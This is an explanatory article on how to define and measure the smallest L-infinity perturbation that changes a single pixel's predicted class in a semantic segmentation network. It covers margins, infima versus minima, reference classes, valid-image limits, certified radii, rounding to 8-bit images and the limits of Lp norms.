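# The smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes one pixel's class in a segmentation network

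## What is a segmentation network, and what does it mean to perturb its input?

A segmentation network is a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. This task is called semantic segmentation. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, list autonomous driving, medical imaging and remote sensing among its applications. Because the network predicts a separate class for each pixel, the stability of that class can be measured at any single pixel. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, proposed measuring it by the smallest change to the image that makes the network predict a different class at that pixel. This measure depends on what the network computes at a pixel, what counts as a change to an image, and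 how the size of that change is measured.

### From an image to a class at every pixel

A colour image of height H and width W is a grid of H × W pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the intensities of red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole image as one list of 3 × H × W values. The network turns this list into K × H × W numbers, where K is the number of classes. Each of these numbers is a score (also called a logit) for one class at one pixel, before any conversion to probabilities. The predicted class at a pixel is the class with the highest score there. Ties are rare, and Cheng and colleagues settle them in favour of the class listed first.

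Suppose a network with three classes gives a pixel near the kerb in a street scene scores of 6.1 for road, 4.7 for sidewalk and 0.9 for car. The prediction is road. The margin at a pixel is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, which is the runner-up unless the text names another. Here the margin is 6.1 − 4.7 = 1.4, while the margin against car is 5.2. The prediction can become sidewalk only if the gap of 1.4 closes, whether the road score falls, the sidewalk score rises, or both.

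Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. In the example, this gives about 79.9% for road, 19.7% for sidewalk and 0.4% for car. The conversion never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't change the prediction.

The stability of a pixel's class depends on both its margin and how strongly its scores respond to changes in the image. The margin is in units of score, so it doesn't tell us how much the image must change to move the scores by that amount. The class of a pixel with a margin of 5 can be easier to change than that of a pixel with a margin of 1 if the first pixel's scores respond much more strongly to the input.

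### Why a change elsewhere in the image matters

The scores at a pixel depend on the colour values of other pixels as well as its own three, and the reach of this dependence depends on how the network computes its scores. In an early design, described in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) started from networks that classify whole images and output a single set of scores per image. The last layers of such a network normally require an input of fixed size. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell rewrote these layers as convolutions, which are filters that apply the same weights at each position of a grid, so the same classifier could process a larger image and return a grid of score sets. For example, a classifier built for images of 227 × 227 pixels returned a 10 × 10 grid for a 500 × 500 image. A final step interpolated this coarse grid back to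 the resolution of the image, so the scores at each pixel were a blend of those at the nearest grid positions.

An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence that output. In the three networks that Shelhamer and colleagues adapted, the receptive fields were 355, 404 and 907 pixels across. A square 404 pixels on a side contains 163,216 pixels, or 489,648 input values at three color values per pixel, all of which can contribute to the scores at one location.

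In newer networks, a pixel's scores can depend on even more distant parts of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other through self-attention. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this global processing with the local filters of convolutional networks. However, the network in that paper processes a large street image as several overlapping or adjoining crops of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and within one pass a pixel outside the crop doesn't affect the scores inside it. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a further shift, from networks designed for segmentation towards general-purpose models trained on internet-scale data. The segmentation part of such a system can be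 very small. In the *DINOv3* (2025) evaluation, it is a single linear classifier trained on the patch features of a frozen model.

Some current networks also organise their output differently. Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov (2021), in *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a network that predicts a set of masks. Each mask has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and one set of class probabilities for the whole mask. A class's score at a pixel is the mask's value there times the mask's probability for that class, summed over all masks. The pixel is assigned the class with the highest score. There is still one number per class per pixel, so everything said above about predictions and margins applies. However, the numbers are on a different scale, so a margin of 0.2 in such a network is not comparable to a margin of 0.2 between logits.

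In all these designs, the kerb pixel's class can change from road to sidewalk even if its own colour values stay the same. Context makes a pixel vulnerable in this way, but Song and colleagues point out that it also makes segmentation networks harder to disrupt, because they use neighbouring pixels and the whole scene to smooth or correct local predictions.

### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is an array of changes to an image, one for each input value. If x is the image and δ the perturbation, the network receives x + δ. The array has the same shape as the image even when we only care about the network's output at one pixel, although many of its entries may be zero. The result must also be a valid image, so if values range from 0 to 1, a red value of 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed,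 2022) includes this requirement in its definition of an allowed perturbation.

Most image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. One step, called a grey level, equals 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that an 8-bit image discards all information finer than this, so a sensible classifier should not respond to it. But networks accept any real number as input, and they do respond to these finer differences. Arnab, Miksik and Torr, in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tried perturbations of at most a quarter of a grey level, which usually disappear when the image is rounded to whole numbers. Every network they tested still lost at least 9% of its intersection over union, the standard quality measure (explained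 below). A perturbation size below one grey level therefore describes how the network behaves as a mathematical function, and the perturbed image may not be one that an 8-bit file can store.

A norm is a rule that gives the size of a whole array as a single number, so we can use it to compare perturbations. Three norms matter here. Suppose an image had only three input values, and a perturbation changed them by +2, −1 and +2 grey levels.

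| Norm | Rule | Size in grey levels | Size on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the largest single change, ignoring signs | 2 | 0.0078 |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squared changes: √(4 + 1 + 4) | 3 | 0.0118 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring signs: 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 | 0.0196 |

The perturbation is the same in every row, so a reported size means little without the norm. From here on, the norm is L-infinity unless stated otherwise. A size of one grey level then means that no colour value in the image changes by more than 1/255, though all of them may change by that much.

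### Adversarial examples, for one decision and for two million

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make image classifiers err by adding perturbations that a person can hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The term usually means an input that the network got right before a small, deliberately chosen perturbation and gets wrong after it. The stability of a pixel's class, however, concerns any change in the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

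A chosen perturbation can change an image's predicted class while being much smaller than random noise that fails to do so. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were made for. Adding random noise and checking whether the class changes is therefore a poor way to find the smallest perturbation that changes it.

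Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation that can be applied to the kerb pixel. If the gap between its road and sidewalk scores were a weighted sum of the input values, moving every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction narrows the gap would shrink it by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of their weights. With the 489,648 inputs of the 404-pixel receptive field, and ε equal to one grey level, the gap would shrink by roughly 1,920 × m. An average weight magnitude of only 0.00073 would be enough to close the pixel's gap of 1.4. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this figure is only an illustration. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the reasoning to hold, and the fast attack they derived from it caused a wide variety of models to misclassify their inputs.

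The early work concerned classification, where the network makes one decision per image. A segmentation network makes one per pixel, or 2,097,152 for a street image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. Rony and colleagues describe finding the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier as a problem with one constraint, that the class be wrong. The corresponding problem for a whole street image has more than two million constraints, one for each pixel. A joint perturbation, as the term is used here, is a single perturbation meant to change the classes of many pixels at once. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed show a street scene in which a joint perturbation of only 0.53 grey levels makes the network misclassify more than 99% of the pixels.

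Changing one pixel's class involves only one constraint, as in classification. The network and input size are the same as in segmentation, with about 6.3 million colour values for an image of these dimensions.

### The datasets and the two accuracy measures

Most experiments in this field use Cityscapes, Pascal VOC or both. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German. It has 5,000 finely labelled images (2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing), and 19 classes count in the evaluation. Pascal VOC consists of internet photographs, with 20 object classes and a background class. Results on the same dataset can refer to different inputs, because experimenters do not always use the full-size images. Arnab and colleagues halved the height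 and width of the Cityscapes images to save memory, and Matyasko and colleagues used only the central part.

Pixel accuracy is the share of labelled pixels whose predicted class is correct. Mean intersection over union penalizes errors on rare classes more heavily. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the label by the number that have it in at least one of them, then averages these ratios over the classes. Suppose an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of a person, and a network predicts road everywhere. Its pixel accuracy is 90%, but its mean intersection over union is only 45%, the average of 90/100 for road and 0/10 for person.

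Real networks show the same gap. On Cityscapes, Matyasko and colleagues report 95.3% pixel accuracy but 68.6% mean intersection over union for PSPNet, a widely studied convolutional network. The strongest network in the 2025 comparison by Kerssies and colleagues reached 84.8% mean intersection over union. The labels used to compute both measures are not perfectly certain. When Cordts and colleagues had 30 images labeled twice by different annotators, the two sets of labels agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear.

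## How is the smallest class-changing perturbation of one pixel defined?

In their 2021 paper on safety metrics, Cheng and colleagues treat each pixel of the output as if it had a small classifier of its own. Fix one pixel, and let c(x) be the class that the network predicts there for the image x. A smallest class-changing perturbation is an array δ such that

- c(x + δ) ≠ c(x), and
- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ′‖∞ for every perturbation δ′ with c(x + δ′) ≠ c(x).

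The double bars with the subscript ∞ stand for the L-infinity norm. In words, δ changes the pixel's class, and no other perturbation that does so has a smaller L-infinity norm. The same δ may also change other pixels' classes.

Several arrays can meet these conditions, but they all have the same norm, which is the measure of the pixel's stability. Suppose a pixel's class changes exactly when one particular red value rises by at least two grey levels. Raising that value by two and leaving the rest of the image alone is a smallest perturbation. So is raising it by two while changing any of the other values by up to two. All these perturbations have a norm of two grey levels. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the smallest perturbation for a whole-image classifier might not be unique either, and picked one arbitrarily.

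The 2021 paper gives no algorithm for finding δ or its norm and reports no measurement of either. Its only algorithm searches for dense clusters of misclassified pixels, and the evaluation shows its results on two unperturbed Cityscapes images.

The idea is older than its use in segmentation. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem of finding the smallest perturbation, measured in the L2 norm, that makes an image classifier output a chosen class. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave an L-infinity version for any change of class, which they called pointwise robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calls a closely related quantity minimum adversarial distortion. If we replace "the label of the image" with "the class at this pixel", the definition of Bastani and colleagues becomes the same as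 that of Cheng and colleagues, except that it uses an infimum instead of a minimum.

### When no smallest perturbation exists

For example, a toy network with a single input value x might give class 1 a fixed score of 0.5 and class 2 a score of x, so that it predicts class 1 at x = 0.3. Increasing x by exactly 0.2 ties the two scores, and the tie rule of Cheng and colleagues picks the lower-numbered class, so the prediction is still class 1. Any larger increase, such as 0.21, 0.201 or 0.2001, changes the prediction to class 2. For every increase that works, a smaller one also works, so the 2021 definition, read literally, gives this pixel no smallest class-changing perturbation.

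The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below. Here it is 0.2, even though a perturbation of size 0.2 doesn't change the pixel's class.

The same thing can happen in real networks whose scores vary continuously with the image. If a perturbation of exactly the threshold size put a new class strictly ahead, a slightly weaker version would too, so the threshold would have to be lower. At the threshold, a new class can therefore at most tie with the original, and whether a smallest perturbation exists depends on how the classes are numbered. If road comes before sidewalk in the list, a tie between them goes to road, so a pixel that ties between the two at its threshold has a smallest perturbation when it starts as sidewalk but not when it starts as road.

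Several definitions avoid this problem. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, count a tie as a change, which gives the toy network a smallest perturbation of exactly 0.2. In the version of their problem that they solve, Rony and colleagues require a rival class to lead by a small positive amount, so the minimum exists but is very slightly larger. If only 8-bit images count, there are finitely many, so a smallest perturbation exists whenever any of them changes the class.

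The choice barely affects the number, but it does affect what one can claim about it. No perturbation smaller than the infimum changes the class, but one of exactly that size may or may not.

### Changed from which class?

Cheng and colleagues compare the new prediction with the old one, while much of the literature compares it with the true class. For example, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, look for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier's output differ from the true label. Rony and colleagues impose this condition on every labelled pixel of an image at once.

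The two versions give the same number when the network classifies the pixel correctly, but they can differ widely when it doesn't. Suppose the kerb pixel is really sidewalk, the network predicts road, and it takes a perturbation of two grey levels to change that prediction. The radius is then two grey levels relative to the predicted class but zero relative to the true class, because the prediction is already wrong without any perturbation.

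The choice of reference class affects the average radius. PSPNet's pixel accuracy on Cityscapes was 95.3%, so with the true class as reference, 4.7% of the labelled pixels would have a radius of zero however stable their predictions were. An average over all pixels would then mix accuracy with stability. With the predicted class as reference, the average reflects only stability, but a large radius isn't always desirable. At a wrongly classified pixel, it means that only a large perturbation can change the wrong prediction.

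The true-class version also needs a label for the pixel. Most pixels in test images have one, but pixels in images from a car on the road do not. The predicted-class version works on any image.

### Changed to which class?

The 2021 definition accepts any new class. A definition can instead name the class that the pixel must change to, as Szegedy and colleagues did for whole images. The any-class value is the smallest of the named-class values, as Bastani and colleagues state for classifiers. If it takes 2 grey levels to change a road pixel's class to sidewalk, 5 to change it to car, and at least 2 to change it to any other class, the pixel's radius is 2.

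The runner-up need not be the closest class, although Bastani and colleagues look only at the runner-up to save computation. The kerb pixel had a margin of 1.4 against sidewalk and 5.2 against car. Suppose again that each gap is a weighted sum of the input values, and ignore the limits of the valid range. Hein and Andriushchenko show that for such linear scores, the L-infinity change needed to close a gap is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gap's weights. If those sums are 175 for sidewalk and 1,300 for car, closing the gap to sidewalk takes a change of 1.4/175 = 0.008, or about two grey levels, while closing the gap to car takes 5.2/1,300 = 0.004, or about one. Car is the closer class despite its much lower score, and a search restricted to sidewalk would overestimate the radius by a factor of at least two.

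Naming the target class is useful when some class changes matter more than others. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work that penalises mistaking a car for a bus less than mistaking it for sky. An any-class radius doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes.

The word "targeted" may refer to the definition or only to the search. Scionis and colleagues steer some of their searches towards a chosen class but accept any misclassification that results, so these searches still estimate the any-class value.

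### Must the perturbed image be valid?

Szegedy and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko, Rony and colleagues, and Scionis and colleagues all require x + δ to be a valid image, but the 2021 equations don't. The requirement removes some candidate perturbations, so it can raise the radius but never lower it.

Restricting inputs to the valid range can also leave no candidates at all. Suppose the fixed score of class 1 in the toy network were 1.2 instead of 0.5. Starting from x = 0.3, the radius would be 0.9 if x could take any value, but class 2 can never win if x must stay between 0 and 1. The infimum of an empty set is infinity by convention, and this seems the right value to record. No input value can move by more than 1 within the valid range, so every finite radius is at most 1, or 255 grey levels, and infinity can't be confused with a real measurement.

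Truly infinite radii should be rare for a working segmentation network, because a radius is infinite only if the network predicts the same class at that position for every possible image. If the network predicts a different class there for any other image of the same size, the difference between the two images is a valid class-changing perturbation, so the radius is finite.

A class-changing perturbation may exist even when a search fails to find one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such experiments, treats the failure of an attack with no size limit as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. It also allows researchers to count any perturbation above a threshold as a failed attack, as long as they state the threshold.

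Bastani and colleagues report the share of inputs whose radius is at or below a threshold, and the average radius among those inputs. With their threshold of 20, five pixels with radii of 0.5, 1, 3, 30 and infinity grey levels give a share of 60% and an average of 1.5 grey levels. This average is finite because it leaves out radii above the threshold, whereas a plain average of all five would be infinite.

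With these choices made, the measure can be written in one line. From here on, a pixel's robustness radius is

r = inf { ‖δ‖∞ : c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and x + δ is a valid image }.

The threshold is defined relative to the pixel's predicted class, and a change to any other class counts. "The smallest perturbation" is shorthand for this threshold, even when no perturbation of exactly that size changes the class.

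### The same boundary from the safe side

*A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (Qu, Li and Wang, 2023) defines a pixel's certified radius as the largest r such that the network predicts the pixel's true class under every perturbation of norm r or less, and leaves the choice of norm open. For a correctly classified pixel, this radius is the same threshold as the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation, approached from below.

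In the original toy network, a tie leaves the prediction at class 1, so every change of size 0.2 or less leaves the prediction unchanged. There is therefore a largest safe size but no smallest class-changing perturbation. If ties went to class 2, the reverse would be true. For a pixel that is already misclassified, no r satisfies the condition of Qu and colleagues, not even zero, so one has to set the value to zero by convention.

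The word "certified" suggests a proven lower bound, and *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) uses it that way for classifiers, with "robust radius" for the exact value. Qu and colleagues define the certified radius as the exact value, but their formula gives an L2 radius for a smoothed model, which averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image, rather than the original network's L-infinity radius. The formula starts from the highest-scoring class, whether or not that class is correct, and they note that it may not be tight. It is good enough for their purpose of ranking pixels by vulnerability and aiming an attack at the weakest ones.

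In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) define a separate radius for each of the two reference classes. Their robustness radius for a pixel uses the true class and is zero if the prediction is wrong. Their stability radius uses the prediction on the unperturbed image, and they propose it for inference, when no labels are available. Both per-pixel formulas give lower bounds on the exact radius. In the L2 norm, the bound is the margin divided by √2 × L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the network's scores can change with the image. If L is 1, a pixel with a margin of 1.4 gets a stability radius of about 0.99. Its robustness radius is the same if the prediction is correct and zero otherwise.

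Massena and colleagues also define a general radius, the smallest budget that pushes a performance measure past a chosen limit. Examples of the measure are the pixel accuracy of a whole image and the share of a group of pixels that keep their original class. If the group contains only one pixel, and the limit is that this pixel must change class, the general radius reduces to the radius defined above. They consider the general radius infeasible to compute exactly in practice, so they use lower bounds instead.

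A simpler version of the problem is to determine whether any perturbation in a fixed set changes the class. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates the range of each class's score over the whole set. If one class always scores highest according to these ranges, the algorithm labels the pixel robust when that class matches the original prediction and nonrobust when it doesn't. If the ranges overlap too much to tell, it labels the pixel unknown. A robust label for all perturbations up to a given L-infinity size would mean that the radius is at least that size.

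### One output pixel, not one input pixel

A pixel's robustness radius concerns a single pixel of the output, and every input pixel may change, but only slightly. It is easy to confuse with the "one-pixel attack", which changes a single input pixel by any amount. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used this attack on networks that classify whole images. It changed the class of about 68% of the small images they tested from a modified version of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 16% of the larger ImageNet images.

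Success at one of these tasks does little to predict success at the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network vulnerable to ordinary small perturbations may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

Attacks that change few input pixels exist for segmentation too. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) limit the number of altered input pixels and try to change as many output pixels as possible from the network's original prediction. On Cityscapes, they reduced the mean intersection over union of DeepLabv3, a convolutional network, from 0.798 to 0.101 by altering 3.33% of the input pixels. Their attack sets each colour value of an altered pixel to 0 or 255, so the perturbation's L-infinity norm can be close to the maximum even when few pixels change.

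*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) uses a "fooling mask" that marks each output pixel with 1 if the attacker wants to change its class and with 0 if its class should stay the same. The mask doesn't specify where the input may change. A mask with a single 1 comes close to the measure discussed here, but it is stricter because all the other pixels must keep their classes. The smallest perturbation that satisfies it can't be smaller than the pixel's robustness radius and may well be larger, since neighbouring pixels often depend on much of the same input.

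| Variant | Question | Published form |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change from the predicted class | How large a perturbation does it take to change this prediction, right or wrong? | Cheng and colleagues; stability radius of Massena and colleagues |
| Smallest change from the true class | How large a perturbation does it take to make this pixel wrong? | Robustness radius of Massena and colleagues; Rony and colleagues, for all pixels jointly |
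| Smallest change to a named class | How large a perturbation does it take to turn this pixel into, say, road? | Szegedy and colleagues, for whole images |
| Largest safe size | Up to what size is the pixel right under every perturbation? | Qu and colleagues |
| Fixed set of perturbations | Can any perturbation in this set change the prediction? | *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* |
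| Change at one pixel only | How large a perturbation changes this pixel's class and no other? | A fooling mask with a single 1, in the notation of *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* |
| Few altered input pixels | Can a change to one or a few input pixels, of any strength, alter the output? | Su and colleagues, for whole images |

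## What does the L-infinity norm measure here, and why is it the usual choice?

A pixel's robustness radius can be defined with any norm. Cheng and colleagues used L-infinity without giving a reason, and noted that readers can easily substitute L1 or L2. The choice matters because it determines which perturbations count as equally large. Under L-infinity, two perturbations are the same size if their largest single changes are equal, regardless of the changes elsewhere in the image.

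### A box around the image

A perturbation has an L-infinity norm of at most ε exactly when each of its entries lies between −ε and +ε. Each entry can vary within this range independently, so raising one red value by ε doesn't restrict how much any other value can change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

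With two input values, the set is a square centred on the image, and with three it is a cube. For a full-size Cityscapes image, it is a box with about 6.3 million dimensions. The valid range may cut off part of the box. If ε is 0.05, for example, a value of 0.98 can move anywhere between 0.93 and 1. The remaining set is still a box, because the valid range is also a separate interval for each value. The radius is the value of ε at which the growing box first reaches images where the network assigns the chosen pixel a different class.

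### The radius when the margin is linear

Suppose the margin against one rival class is linear in the input near the image. A perturbation d then changes the margin from m to m + w·d, where w·d = w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ. Each weight wᵢ is the change in the margin per unit increase in the i-th input value.

Because the values move independently, we can find the worst perturbation one value at a time. The term wᵢdᵢ can't fall below −ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that limit when dᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ. Doing this for every value lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no perturbation in the box lowers it further. The margin therefore reaches zero at the size given by the formula already used for the kerb pixel:

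r = m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that their fast attack, which moves every value by the same amount, is the most damaging perturbation in the box for logistic regression, a two-class linear classifier.

For example, suppose the margin is 1.2 and the weights are (3, −1, 2). The absolute weights add up to 6, so the radius is 1.2/6 = 0.2. The box has eight corners, one for each combination of signs, and the worst perturbation, (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), is the only corner that brings the margin to zero at this size. With n non-zero weights, it is one corner in 2ⁿ, so random noise of the same size is very unlikely to match it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with a mean of zero has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum.

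The valid range can make the radius larger. Suppose the first input value is 0.1 and the other two are 0.5. The first value can now fall by only 0.1, which lowers the margin by 0.3. The other two must lower it by the remaining 0.9, and since their absolute weights add up to 3, each has to move by 0.3.

| Input value | Weight | Change with no range limit | Effect on margin | Change when the first value can fall by only 0.1 | Effect on margin |
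|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Second | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Third | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total effect | | | −1.2 | | −1.2 |
| Radius | | 0.2 | | 0.3 | |

In general, the radius is the smallest ε at which the sum of |wᵢ| × min(ε, aᵢ) reaches the margin, where aᵢ is how far value i can move in the harmful direction and stay valid. If the sum is still below the margin when every value has moved as far as it can, this rival can't match the current class in any valid image. The correction is minor for very small radii. In an 8-bit image, every value other than 0 and 255 can move at least one grey level in both directions, so only values of 0 or 255 can require a correction when the radius is below one grey level.

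### Several rivals

With several rival classes, the radius is the smallest of their ratios. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this rule for linear classifiers and uses it at each step of an attack on non-linear ones.

The kerb pixel's nearest rival was not the runner-up, and the three-value example shows how this can mislead a search. We again ignore the range limit and add a second rival with a margin of 1.8 and weights (5, 4, −3). It is further behind on score, but its absolute weights sum to 12, so its ratio is 0.15 and it becomes the nearest rival. The perturbation (−0.15, −0.15, 0.15) closes its gap but leaves the margin against the runner-up at exactly 1.2, so someone watching only the runner-up would see no progress.

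These results are exact only if the scores are linear, and the evidence on real networks is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more in the direction of the fast attack than in random directions. But Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9 on two datasets of small images. Both findings can be true, because a score made of many short linear pieces with slightly different slopes can still be nearly linear overall.

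### Radii below one grey level

Radii below one grey level seem to be common in ordinary segmentation networks, though they may not correspond to any image that an 8-bit file can store. On Cityscapes, Rony and colleagues found perturbations that each made at least 99% of the labelled pixels wrong, with norms averaging 0.26 grey levels for one convolutional network and 0.33 for a transformer. If a perturbation changes a pixel's class, that pixel's radius is at most the perturbation's norm. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't produce valid 8-bit images.

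The effect of saving such an image depends on the rounding rule. If the original image holds whole numbers, rounding to the nearest one erases every change smaller than half a grey level, so a perturbation with a norm of 0.26 disappears. A change of 0.7 grows to a full grey level. *DMS* (2024) also considers rounding up and truncating, which treat increases and decreases differently. If the original value is 120, truncation turns 119.7 into 119 but turns 120.3 back into 120. Its method uses the network's gradient to choose how to round the values, so that the attack is more likely to still work after the image is saved.

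Carlini and Wagner observe that rounding rarely matters for an attack that moves values by 10% of their range, but can't be ignored for their own, much smaller perturbations. They rounded each result and, when they needed to restore the attack's quality, changed one pixel value at a time, which never failed. They could also make an ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by one grey level.

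If the definition allowed only 8-bit images, every finite radius would be a whole number of grey levels, at least as large as the unrestricted radius rounded up. For a linear margin, ties aside, it would equal the rounded-up value, because the worst corner of a box with a whole-number size is itself an 8-bit image. For a real network it could be larger, because the class may change somewhere between 8-bit images without changing at any of the nearest ones.

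The restricted version describes what could happen to an actual image file, but it is coarse. Pixels with unrestricted radii of 0.1 and 0.9 grey levels could both get a value of 1. The unrestricted version is therefore better for ranking pixels, although a camera could not record a change of 0.1 grey levels.

### Reasons for using L-infinity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the L-infinity norm on the grounds that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input. This condition applies to each input value separately, so a limit on the largest change expresses it directly.

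The L-infinity norm also makes the radius easy to interpret. If a pixel's radius is three grey levels, any perturbation that changes its class must change at least one colour value by three grey levels or more. This interpretation doesn't depend on image size. Adding one grey level to every value has an L-infinity norm of one grey level in both a thumbnail and a full street image, whereas its L1 and L2 norms grow with the number of values.

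The precision argument gives a good reason to regard a radius well below one grey level as a defect, but we can't use it to judge how much better a radius of six grey levels is than one of three.

The L-infinity norm is also computationally convenient for attacks with a fixed budget. Such an attack often steps outside the allowed set and has to return to the nearest point inside it. Because the set is a box, this only requires clipping each value to its own interval, and the same operation keeps the image valid. Minimising the norm by plain gradient descent is harder. Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they tried it, because the norm penalises only the largest entry and leaves the others free to grow. They had to replace it with a penalty on all entries above a threshold.

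Boxes also suit programs that try to prove that a class can't change. A box is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and two linear inequalities per input value are enough to describe it. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* explains that an earlier verification method for segmentation was limited to L-infinity perturbations because its software could handle only polytopes. The newer method supports general Lp norms, the family that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity, so this is now a weaker reason to choose L-infinity.

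The L-infinity norm is probably also chosen partly because a radius measured in it is easier to compare with published results. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that most work on adversarial examples uses either L2 or L-infinity.

### The number of changed values

We can't tell from a radius of two grey levels whether changing the class takes one altered value or six million. With a margin of 1.2, the weights (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) both give a radius of 0.2, but changing the class at that radius takes a change to one value in the first case and to all three in the second. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that a single norm is inadequate for assessing robustness.

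The L-infinity norm doesn't depend on how many values change, which is an advantage for a guarantee. A certificate of two grey levels covers every perturbation that changes each value by at most two levels, whether it changes one value or all of them. When the aim is to compare pixels or to explain why one is fragile, the radius leaves out useful information, which a second measure, such as the number of values that must change, would supply.

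### Patches, weather and movement

A small L-infinity bound excludes many changes that a camera meets on the road. A 50 × 50 pixel sticker covers only about 0.12% of a full-size Cityscapes image, but it changes values by 255 grey levels where it turns black into white. Thick fog can shift most of the image by many grey levels at once. Shifting the whole image sideways by just one pixel can cause a very large change at a sharp edge. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight rotations and translations, which people hardly notice but which can be large in any Lp norm.

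Making the box bigger doesn't solve the problem. A box of 128 grey levels around any image contains a uniform mid-grey picture, because no value is more than 128 steps from the middle of the range. If the network gives a pixel different classes in the original image and the grey picture, that pixel's radius is at most 128 grey levels, however good the network is. No certificate for such a pixel can cover a black-to-white sticker.

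Cheng and colleagues distinguish robustness to pixel-level perturbations from robustness to "natural transformations" such as weather, and their definition concerns the first. A certificate still covers haze so faint that no value changes by more than the certified amount. Stronger haze, stickers and camera movement need separate tests, and a large L-infinity radius isn't evidence that a network would pass them.

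### Visibility

Researchers often use Lp norms to estimate how visible a change is, but the evidence that they measure this well is weak. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) state that these norms do not correlate with human judgment, and they built a database of human ratings to help find better measures. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distance measures with people's judgments of when two images become just noticeably different. None matched those judgments. The 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L-infinity, came closest, but its results still varied considerably. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in an Lp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

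One alternative is to measure distance with a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a network and agrees well with human judgments of similarity. But an LPIPS distance can't be expressed in grey levels, and it depends on which network is used.

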